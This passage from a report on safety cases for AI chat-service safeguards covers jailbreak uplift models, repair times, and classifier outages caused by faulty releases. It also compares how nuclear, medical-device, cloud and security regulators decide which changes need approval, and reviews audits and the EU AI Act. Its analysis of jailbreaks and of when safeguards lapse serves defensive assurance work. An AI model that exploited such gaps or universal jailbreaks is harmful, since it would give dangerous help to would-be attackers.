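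| C2: The risk from that route stays below the limit if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies. | Red-team tests, a model of the risk, and the policies |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use. | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards |

Timing comes in under C2. The developer promises to correct the service within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, so its tests have to give a cautious forecast of the risk a month ahead. Three policies put this into practice:

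1. Test the assistant and its safeguards before launch, and launch only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. Keep testing while the assistant is in use, with a red team that looks for new jailbreaks wherever real attackers would.
3. If the forecast exceeds the limit, strengthen the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

The month is a placeholder. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to hold drills before launch, which would show how quickly they can really respond.

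### The uplift model

To estimate the risk, the developer compares a world with the assistant to a world without it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) is the expected harm per year when people can use the assistant with its safeguards. R(none) is the expected harm per year if the developer never releases it. The difference, U, is called the uplift. Both risks have the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, taken over all t from zero upwards

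- a is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money, for example.
- t is the time a person spends on an attempt.
- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how long people are willing to keep trying.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. It is p_none(t) without the assistant, p_pre(t) with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post(t) with the safeguards.

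Experts estimate p_none and p_pre. The developer works out p_post from the red team's results, using the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a person has made so far, and Q is the number a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards. E(r) is the total time a person needs to get past the safeguards for r requests, and it varies from person to person. If Q is 5, 100 requests take 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the same 100 requests take 40 days, and some people will give up before then.

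As an example with invented numbers, suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Half of the novices give up after 20 days and the other half after 60. The safeguards double the time each request takes, so a novice who spends 20 days gets only as far as they would in 10 days without safeguards.

| | Success within 20 days | Success within 60 days | Expected damage per year |
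|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | $250 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 1.5% | $90 million |

The uplift is $90 million minus $30 million, or $60 million a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

The paper's printed equation for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, where the definitions call for p_none. In the example, this would make R(none) $250 million and the uplift minus $160 million. Since safeguards can only slow people down, the printed equation could never give a positive uplift, and anyone who used it would conclude that every assistant was safe, however weak its safeguards were.

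The equation for p_post can also underestimate the risk when safeguards are very strong. It assumes that people keep making the same requests however long each one takes. A real person would stop using the assistant and look elsewhere, so the developer should never let p_post fall below p_none.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) instead says that confident numerical estimates of catastrophic risk are not yet feasible, and sets a largely qualitative standard for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model is probably more useful for comparing options, such as a repair time of one week versus one month, than for showing that the risk is below a particular number.

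### Three months to spare, or less

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate.

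With illustrative parameters, the risk crossed the limit three months after the failure, so a one-month repair period is short enough in this example. The risk rises slowly because even someone with the assistant's full help needs a long time to succeed.

The result depends on the assumption that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. News of the jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would then cross the limit sooner.

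The developer's month also starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice the failure and a month to correct it, the risk will already have crossed the limit.

Repairs can be fast. Anthropic reported that training a new classifier against known jailbreaks took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could add days. In a test on recorded attacks, training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But on one set of harmless biology questions, the share that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer that makes many such repairs may later face pressure to loosen the classifier.

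### Are the tested safeguards the ones in use?

Claim C2.2.1.3, which sits beneath C2, is that the safeguards in the red team's tests are a conservative proxy for those in use, meaning that the safeguards in use should be at least as hard to get past.

According to Clymer and colleagues, the tests differ from deployment only in that the developer retrains more often, after every three harmful requests that a tester gets answered or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. This seems to make the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones. The justification is an expert judgement that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. If a novice could use ten, one jailbreak might yield ten useful answers before the next retraining instead of three, and the tests would overstate the effort needed per answer by a factor of about three.

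Another difficulty is that a developer who retrains daily uses 365 versions of its classifiers a year, so the red team is really testing the retraining process. That is reasonable if each new version keeps the last one's protection and adds to it. But retraining can make a classifier worse at something it used to do well, as Ma, Yang and Kästner found when they compared versions of GPT-3.5.

The second policy, continual testing, should catch some of these losses, but skilled testers need time. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions. Only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. At eight hours a day, that is more than six days' work, so a developer that retrained daily would have replaced the classifier several times before such a tester finished.

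The classifiers Anthropic later put into use were smaller than the ones in that challenge and had to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to get past. When it replayed recorded attacks, the new system blocked 98.3% and the old one 93.1%. This is encouraging, but the recorded attacks came from people who were trying to beat an early version, so they may not reveal the new system's own weaknesses.

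In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and to cut costs. Before a significant change, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Smaller changes need no such test, so C2.2.1.3 would depend on somebody correctly judging which changes are significant, and Release 41 of the example chat service might have looked small.

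Automated attackers could make it practical to test every version. Anthropic (2026) built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it had run on three generations of production classifiers between April and September. A developer could run such a system at each release and periodically use human testers to check that it still finds what they find.

### Failures that the developer causes

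C3, the claim that the safeguards stay in place, rests partly on a judgement about outsiders. That judgement is weaker for services built on other companies' software. In 2026, for example, attackers published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials, and they could have used the same access to switch off a guardrail.

Even if the judgement about outsiders is right, it does not cover a faulty release by the developer itself. The other support for C3 is the developer's commitment to its three policies, which require it to test and to respond to signs of risk. But a developer can follow these policies sincerely and still make a mistake. Nobody at the chat company decided to remove a safeguard in release 41, but requests about weapons stopped reaching the stricter model, even though it was still running.

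Whether release 41 would make C3 false depends on how C3 is worded. Clymer and colleagues write in their summary that the safeguards will stay in place and "maintain effectiveness", but in the full case they write only that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. A reviewer who read the second version literally could accept C3 because the company had removed no safeguards. The summary's wording is better, but it needs evidence about releases, such as the results of the schema check and the router test.

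Such a failure can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so the fault also disabled one of the ways to discover it.

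Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It also concluded that other faults of this kind were now more likely, and changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

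In another incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. An assurance case based only on the time from discovery to repair would have covered just the last 90 minutes of that period.

Testing the classifiers harder would probably not have exposed the eleven-month fault, because participants in Anthropic's bug bounty use separate access that the company sets up for them, and the classifiers were running there. The chat company could find this kind of fault by sending a harmless test request, which the classifier should always block, along every route into the service once an hour. If the service answered one, an alarm would go off. This would detect a safeguard that was switched off or bypassed, but not a classifier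 whose catch rate had fallen from 95% to 85%.

### Days of weakened protection

The chat company can estimate how much exposure its own faulty releases create:

days of weakened protection per year = releases per year × share that are faulty × days to find and reverse each fault

Suppose a company makes 52 releases a year, 2% of them weaken a safeguard, and it takes five days to find and reverse each faulty release. A safeguard would then be weakened for an average of about 5.2 days a year (52 × 0.02 × 5). But the number of faulty releases varies from year to year, with a 35% chance of none and a 28% chance of two or more.

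In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Another 5.2 days would add 7% to 14%. But Anthropic acknowledges that a day with a classifier down may be worse than a day with a jailbreak available, because without the classifier people can get dangerous answers with no special effort.

More frequent releases increase the exposure unless each one is less likely to be faulty. If the company released once a day, with 2% of releases still faulty and each fault still lasting five days, it would have weakened protection for about 35 days a year, allowing for faults that overlap. To get back to 5.2 days, it would have to reduce the share of faulty releases to about 0.3%.

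The calculation is even more sensitive to faults that stay hidden. Suppose 1 fault in 20 lasts eleven months and the rest last five days. The average exposure rises from 5.2 to about 22 days a year, and more than three quarters of it comes from the eleven-month faults, which occur about once in 19 years. A company could operate for a decade without seeing one and believe that five days was typical.

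For slow harms, the longest gap also matters more than the yearly total. Someone who needs 60 days of help gets a twelfth of it from a five-day gap but could get all of it during an eleven-month gap. The case should therefore include a limit on how long any fault can go unnoticed, with evidence from drills in which engineers disable a safeguard in a test copy of the service and the people on duty have to find the fault.

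### Harms that take only hours

The argument fails if an attacker can get everything they need before the developer repairs the fault. Clymer and colleagues concede that a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough in such cases, and leave the problem to future work.

*Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Suppose faulty releases switch such classifiers off completely for 5.2 days a year, attempts are spread evenly, and the harm requires only an hour of help. The average success rate then rises from 4.4% to about 5.6%. The faults cover 1.4% of the year but increase the number of successes by about a quarter.

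Attackers may not spread their attempts evenly over the year. If news of the fault got out and half of the year's attempts came during those 5.2 days, about 45% of all attempts would succeed.

Faster repair helps, but it no longer gives the company a safe period. Reversing each fault in five hours instead of five days would reduce exposure to 5.2 hours a year. Evenly spread attempts would then succeed only slightly more often than before, but anyone who tried during those hours could still get the help they needed.

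Some slow harms belong in this group too. An attacker might get a plan from the assistant in one afternoon and then need six months to carry it out. Repairing the safeguard the next day would not take back the answers. The developer therefore has to compare its repair time with how long the attacker needs the assistant.

Anthropic's risk report assumes that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This is plausible, since some questions arise only when a step goes wrong. But the report acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

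The answer can also change when the company upgrades its model. A more capable model may give in one response what used to take 20, which would shorten the time an attacker needs even if the safeguards stay the same. The three-month estimate would then be stale evidence, so its input manifest should include the model version.

The chat company would have to sort its categories of harm by how long an attacker needs the service. Some biological and chemical weapons may take long enough for the repair-time argument to add real support to the assurance case. A fraudster may need only one convincing message, and sexual content involving minors does harm as soon as the service produces it. For these last two categories, the company has to rely on stopping a faulty release before it reaches users, and on blocking answers whenever a safeguard cannot run.

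## How regulated industries decide which changes need new approval

When a fault could cause serious harm within hours, the chat company has to catch it before release. An outside reviewer could approve every release, but few could keep up with weekly releases, so someone has to decide which changes need approval. Regulators of security products, nuclear plants, medical devices and cloud services have each written a rule for deciding this. A significant change is one that needs new review or approval under such a rule, either before or after the change is made.

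### Security products: minor and major changes

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. An independent laboratory evaluates one version of a product, and a national scheme certifies that version. If the developer then fixes a bug, the certificate does not automatically cover the new version.

The procedure for extending it is called assurance continuity. Its purpose, according to CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the standard's development board, is to get assured products to customers "in a timely and efficient manner". The board has since issued version 3.1, available in Japanese as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024).

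A change is major if it weakens the assurance that the evaluation provided, and minor if it doesn't. Major changes need new work by independent evaluators. The developer makes the first judgement and justifies it in an impact analysis report. According to IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, a change counts as minor only if the developer can vouch for it without a third-party evaluation. New products and functions don't count as minor.

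If the scheme accepts the report, the certificate covers the new version. IC3S's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024), from India's scheme, presents this as a way to avoid "detailed and costly re-evaluation". A major change requires re-evaluation, but Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), a guide for smart cards, explains that evaluators try to reuse earlier results. The developer can usually sell the new version in the meantime, but not as a certified product.

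### Nuclear plants: eight questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant on the basis of a safety analysis report, which does much of the work of a safety case. The operator can change the plant without asking the NRC if the change passes the test in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the federal rule. The operator has to answer eight questions. Would the change:

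1. make an accident that the report already covers more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make a new type of accident possible?
6. make possible a malfunction with a new kind of result?
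7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. depart from the methods that the report uses to show that the plant is safe?

The operator needs a licence amendment before making the change if any answer is yes, or if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Otherwise, the operator can go ahead but must keep a written record of the reasons and send the NRC a brief summary of all such changes at least every 24 months.

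The eighth question is unusual because it concerns the evidence. An operator that replaces the program used to calculate the plant's peak temperature may need approval even if the plant itself stays the same. A change to part of the existing method is exempt if its results are cautious or essentially the same as before. In the chat service, a new model for marking the red team's results would raise the same question.

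### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI-enabled devices in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), an earlier draft covered only machine learning, but the FDA widened the scope to other kinds of AI.

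A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a test set that the developers have never seen. The impact assessment might include the risk that training on scans from new machines makes the program worse on scans from old ones, and the protocol would then need a separate test for those.

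The FDA decides which kinds of change to a medical device are acceptable, and the maker then decides whether a particular change fits the plan. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### Cloud services: notice instead of permission

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Under its older process, described in *Significant Changes*, a change was significant if it was likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of the system, and some kinds of significant change needed an agency's approval. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that providers could notify their customers instead of seeking approval.

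The provider classifies each change under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

| Category | Examples | Notice to customers and FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches without breaking changes; tuning performance settings | None |
| Adaptive | Updates with known breaking changes; adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
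| Transformative | Replacing a critical supplier; adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | First plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 before; further notices within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verifying the change |

A change that moves the service to a different certification class needs a new assessment. In an emergency, the provider can make any significant change and supply the paperwork afterwards. Every notice must include the category, the reasons for choosing it, an impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change.

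Providers could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026. The rules become mandatory for already certified services on 1 January 2027, followed by a grace period.

The notice periods are long for a company that releases weekly. Thirty business days is six weeks, so the company would have to describe a transformative change about six releases ahead. After an adaptive change, two more releases might go out before customers heard about it.

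### Release 41 under each rule

None of these rules applies to dangerous answers from a chatbot, but the company could borrow their tests. The assurance case would take the place of the safety analysis report, and a dangerous answer that reached a user would count as an accident.

The policy team thought that splitting "weapons" in two was tidying a list, but release 41 sent requests about weapons to the ordinary model. Each rule gives a different result depending on which of these descriptions goes on the form:

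| Rule | As the team saw the release | As it really was |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Minor, if the company can vouch for the new classifier itself | Major: independent evaluators examine it before it is certified |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | No to all eight questions: the company releases it and files its reasons | Yes to question 1, at least: approval before release |
| Device change plan | Allowed if the plan covers splitting a category and the release passes the plan's tests | Stopped, if one of the tests sends each new label to the router |
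| FedRAMP | Adaptive, because of the breaking change: notice afterwards | Arguably transformative, because the service's risk has changed: notice six weeks before |

It is more useful to compare the rules by whether following each one would have led the team to discover the fault. The right-hand column matters less, because a team that knew about the fault would simply have added two routing rules.

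Someone who didn't know that the router matched labels by name could honestly have answered no to all eight nuclear questions. An evaluator who read the company's impact analysis report might have asked about the router, but only if the report mentioned it.

FedRAMP's examples would at least have helped classify the change. The policy team had raised the schema's major version number, which marked a breaking change, and routine updates can't include breaking changes. FedRAMP also expects providers to verify existing functions after an adaptive change. Sending the router one request with each label would have exposed the fault. Without that check, about 140 dangerous answers could have reached users in the two weeks before the notice was due.

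The device rule works best here because the tests are part of the approval. The company would have chosen them months earlier, when nobody had a deadline to meet. But the tests would have caught the fault only if somebody had thought to test the router after a schema change.

### A change plan for the example service

The chat company could write a plan modeled on the device rule. A reviewer from outside the release team would approve it once a year. The plan below uses release 40 as its baseline, and its limits are invented.

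| Change approved in advance | Limits | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier with the same labels | It catches at least 95% of serious requests overall, and no category falls more than 2 points below release 40 | E1 on hidden prompts; the output filter on dangerous answers written for the requests that the classifier missed |
| Split a serious category | The new categories cover everything in the old one, and all of them count as serious | The schema check; E2 with every label; the retraining tests, with relabelled prompts; a person compares the definitions |
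| Send more requests to the stricter model | At peak traffic, the model answers at least 99.9% of requests on time | E2; a test under heavy traffic |
| Make the output filter stricter | It blocks at most 1% of harmless answers | Saved harmless and dangerous answers; a test under heavy traffic |

Any other change to a safeguard goes to the reviewer before release. This includes loosening a threshold, merging or deleting categories, replacing the underlying language model, accepting voice messages, letting a safeguard fail open, and editing the plan itself.

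The impact assessment explains why the tests are enough. For splitting a category, it might list four risks:

- Another component may still use the old label. The schema check and E2 cover the router, but the company would need to add a check for any other component that reads labels.
- The new definitions may leave a gap, so a person compares them with the old one.
- The classifier may confuse the two new categories. This does little harm, because requests in both go to the stricter model.
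- The new classifier may miss requests that the filter also handles badly, which is why the retraining tests cover both.

The assessment also has to cover the changes together, because each could stay within its own limit while the service as a whole got worse. The plan therefore sets an overall limit of 0.5 successful requests per 1,000 serious ones, which is half the limit in G0, the case's main claim. If the company's estimate goes above 0.5, the next release needs the reviewer's approval.

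The original release 41 would have failed the schema check. The repaired version would have passed, but it would still have gone to the reviewer because it included a lower filter threshold. The lower threshold also took the estimate just over the overall limit.

A plan like this works best for changes the company can foresee. If attackers discover that the filter can't read text hidden in images, the fix may need a new component that nobody planned for. The company would then need the reviewer to approve the fix at short notice, or a process for releasing urgent fixes first and reviewing them afterwards.

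### Too much review and too little

Good figures are hard to find on how many devices have change plans or how long a Common Criteria re-evaluation takes. There is more evidence about misclassified changes. It comes mostly from nuclear power and mostly concerns changes that got too much review.

Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that industry practice differed in some areas from what the agency's staff expected. At the time, operators were applying for licence amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant, and they withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned they would need an amendment. The NRC revised the rule in 1999, and NRC (1999) discussed the "minimal increase principle", under which a very small increase in risk does not require approval.

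The problem recurred during the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC found that some applicants had put too much detail into Tier 1, the most protected part of a reactor's design description, so operators had to seek approval for changes of minimal safety significance. They also had to show that the reasons for a change outweighed any safety lost by making the plant less standard. They succeeded in every case, and the NRC now proposes to drop that requirement. It may have wasted time, since every request met it, but it may also have discouraged weak requests.

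Unclear guidance can have the same effect. In November 2026, the NRC proposed removing wording that "gave a mistaken impression" about digital upgrades, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Some people had read the wording as barring operators from using 10 CFR 50.59 to modernise the systems that shut down a reactor or respond to an accident. Operators who believed this may have kept old equipment longer than necessary. The draft also clarifies that the guidance is meant to address software common cause failure, in which one software fault disables several systems at once.

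FedRAMP described requiring permission for changes as one of the largest historical incentives for cloud providers to build separate versions of their services for the government. A provider that does this must patch and test both versions.

This evidence probably makes overclassification look more common than it is. Regulators see requests for approval that wasn't needed, but if an operator wrongly decides that approval is unnecessary, they receive no request and may discover the mistake only through an inspection or an accident.

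CrowdStrike's faulty file of detection rules shows that a dangerous change can look routine. FedRAMP lists "updating security service or endpoint signatures" as an example of a routine recurring change, and the description fits such files well. A provider following FedRAMP's current rules in good faith could have told nobody about the file before computers began to crash.

### When the company classifies its own changes

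Under all four rules, the organisation that wants to make a change is the first to classify it. Its engineers know the system best, but they also have a deadline, and the stricter category means more work and a later release. Even honest people tend to put doubtful cases in the category that lets them finish sooner.

Each rule limits the company's own judgement in a different way. Under Common Criteria, somebody outside the company reads the impact analysis report before the certificate covers the new version. A nuclear operator has to put its reasoning in writing, but the NRC may not receive even a summary for 24 months, which is 104 releases at one a week. The device rule leaves the least room for judgement because the FDA has already approved the list of changes and their limits.

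FedRAMP requires providers to keep records of how they classified their changes and to produce them on request. It can also make a provider delay changes or get them approved in advance as part of a formal corrective action plan. That gives providers a reason to classify honestly, but only if someone reads the records. Routine changes generate no notice, so a change wrongly classified as routine is the least likely to attract attention.

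Small changes can also add up to a large one. If each weekly release made serious requests 2% more likely to succeed, and the company called every increase minimal, the success rate would almost reach the limit in G0 within a year without any release needing approval.

Under Japan's Common Criteria scheme, IPA requires a developer that has made several minor changes in a row to check their total effect since the product was first certified, as well as the effect of the latest change. The certificate also keeps its original expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, so a developer can't extend it indefinitely through minor changes.

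Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, the operator evaluates each new change as if the safety analysis report already included the changes evaluated since its last update. This helps engineers see how a new change interacts with recent ones, but it also moves the baseline, so an increase that was minimal last year becomes part of the starting point this year.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed an optional method that would also limit total risk. Operators could use risk calculations to show that the increase from a change was minimal. One change could add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and the total yearly chance would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000), according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

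A plant that began with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 could make nearly 160 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching the limit on the total. The operator would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and more than one layer of protection. The committee noted that the method depends on the quality of the risk calculation, and that updating the calculation could itself change the result.

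Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes another part of the proposal, which would let operators change some analysis methods without approval if they followed a validation programme that the NRC had approved. The NRC would then review the process for checking methods instead of each method. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

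A device plan can prevent gradual decline if its limits are set relative to the version the FDA reviewed, not just the previous version. FedRAMP's notification rules have no test for several changes taken together, so a provider could replace a critical system in six stages and classify each stage as adaptive, even though the whole replacement would have been transformative.

The chat company's change plan uses Japan's fixed starting point and the NRC's proposed limit on the total. To check its classifications, the company could have someone outside the release team re-examine a random sample of the changes that engineers called routine. Suppose the company makes 520 changes a year and wrongly classes ten of them as routine. If the reviewer examines one routine change in ten, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. The reviewer would still have to recognise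 it, and a random sample could easily miss the most dangerous one.

The release pipeline can catch the more obvious cases by classifying changes from the files. A new major version of the schema, a higher blocking score in the filter or a different underlying model would automatically keep a change out of the routine category. Engineers could move a change into a stricter category on their own, but would need someone outside the team to sign off on moving it into a more lenient one.

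## Audits and certificates for AI safeguards

Customers, insurers and regulators can rarely inspect a chat service's safeguards, so they often rely on an auditor's report. An audit takes weeks or months. If the company releases a new version every week, the version the auditor examined will have been replaced before anyone reads the report.

### What an auditor can vouch for

Suppose an auditor examines only release 40, starting the day it goes live, and spends four weeks testing its safeguards and two more writing the report. By then, users have release 46. If 2% of releases weaken a safeguard, there is an 11% chance that at least one of the six new releases did so. After a year of weekly releases, the chance is 65%. Engineers can still use the report as a baseline for comparing later releases with a version that an outsider has tested.

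The auditor could examine the release process instead. Reading the company's procedures is not enough, since the procedures behind release 41 may have looked good on paper. It would be better to submit the original release 41 to a copy of the pipeline, along with other faulty releases the auditor prepared in secret, and count how many the pipeline stops. The result applies until the company changes the pipeline, so the company should tell the auditor whenever it does.

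An auditor can also look back over a period, such as January to June, and check whether each of the 26 releases went through the required steps. If one release skipped the schema check and the auditor reads the records of only ten releases, picked at random, the auditor has a 38% chance of finding the faulty one. But a program can read a pipeline's records, so checking all 26 should take little extra work. The auditor then has to make sure that nobody could have edited the records.

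An audit report on a past period does not cover the next release. It may also show only that the company carried out its checks, when customers want to know whether those checks were adequate. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with release 41 if the company had followed rules that did not require the schema check.

The scope of an audit matters as much as its timing. For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms its contractors used. An auditor who tested only the public service during those months could have truthfully reported that the classifiers were running.

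### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers matters such as who is responsible for a system, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certification body returns at least once a year for a smaller audit. The organisation has to reassess its risks when it proposes a significant change, but it decides for itself which changes are significant.

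SOC 2 reports are written by accountants about a service company's controls, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a step meant to prevent or detect a problem, such as requiring a second engineer to approve each release. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

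Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. None of these is about whether a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent. The chat company could list its schema check as one of its controls, and the auditor would then test it. If the company left the check out, the auditor could give a clean report without looking at the router's rules.

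OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists SOC 2 Type II audits among the ways the company checks its security controls. These controls protect things such as customer data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The audits are not evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests. The framework also names ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on OpenAI's approach to risk, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor has certified the company.

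AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI, published it in 2025. The standard combines an audit of a company's controls with tests of its agent, including attempts to make the agent produce harmful output. Under the 2025 version, outside testers repeat these attempts at least every three months, and a certificate lasts a year.

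| Scheme | What the auditor examines | How often | What a new release does to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | At least yearly, with a full audit every three years | Usually nothing, because the certificate covers the organisation's management |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the listed controls worked over a past period | Usually yearly | Nothing; a later report covers the release if its period includes it |
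| AIUC-1 | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour | Tests at least every three months; a full audit yearly | The next round of tests covers it |

AIUC-1 would have given the chat company the best chance of finding the fault in release 41, because it is the only one of the three that routinely includes attacks on the product. After that release, 5 in 1,000 requests about weapons succeeded. Testers who sent 200 such requests would have had a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But if the fault appeared at a random point between two quarterly tests, an average of about 450 dangerous answers would have reached users before the next test began.

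Testing every week would shorten that delay, but outside testers would find it expensive, and tests short enough to finish in a week might be too shallow to find much. The company could run the weekly tests itself, and the outside testers could check them each quarter. A SOC 2 auditor could then confirm that the company had tested every release. None of the three schemes would provide the argument that connects these results to G0, the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 serious requests succeed. That argument is in the assurance case, which the auditor would also have to read.

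### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules on changes, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most general chat services are outside this category.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act's 2024 text defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

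Suppose a recruitment tool has a guardrail that hides applicants' ages from the model. If the provider's first assessment covered monthly retraining within stated limits, retraining within those limits would not count as a substantial modification. Removing the guardrail to make the tool faster probably would, because the tool might then discriminate by age.

This works much like the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration authorises for medical devices, except that the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment. No outsider has to agree that the planned changes are safe, or that an unplanned one is too small to need a new assessment.

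According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company that deploys AI bought from someone else takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system in a way that makes its use high-risk. For example, an engineer might add a routing rule that sends job applications to a general chatbot for ranking, and think of it as an ordinary configuration change.

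None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The EU postponed them this year, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards needed, on quality management. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

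### Model reports under the EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and its chapter on safety covers risks such as help with biological weapons. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can comply in other ways. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026.

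A developer that follows the code writes a Model Report, which is much like a safety case. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe each version of the model in use, including how the safeguards differ between versions.

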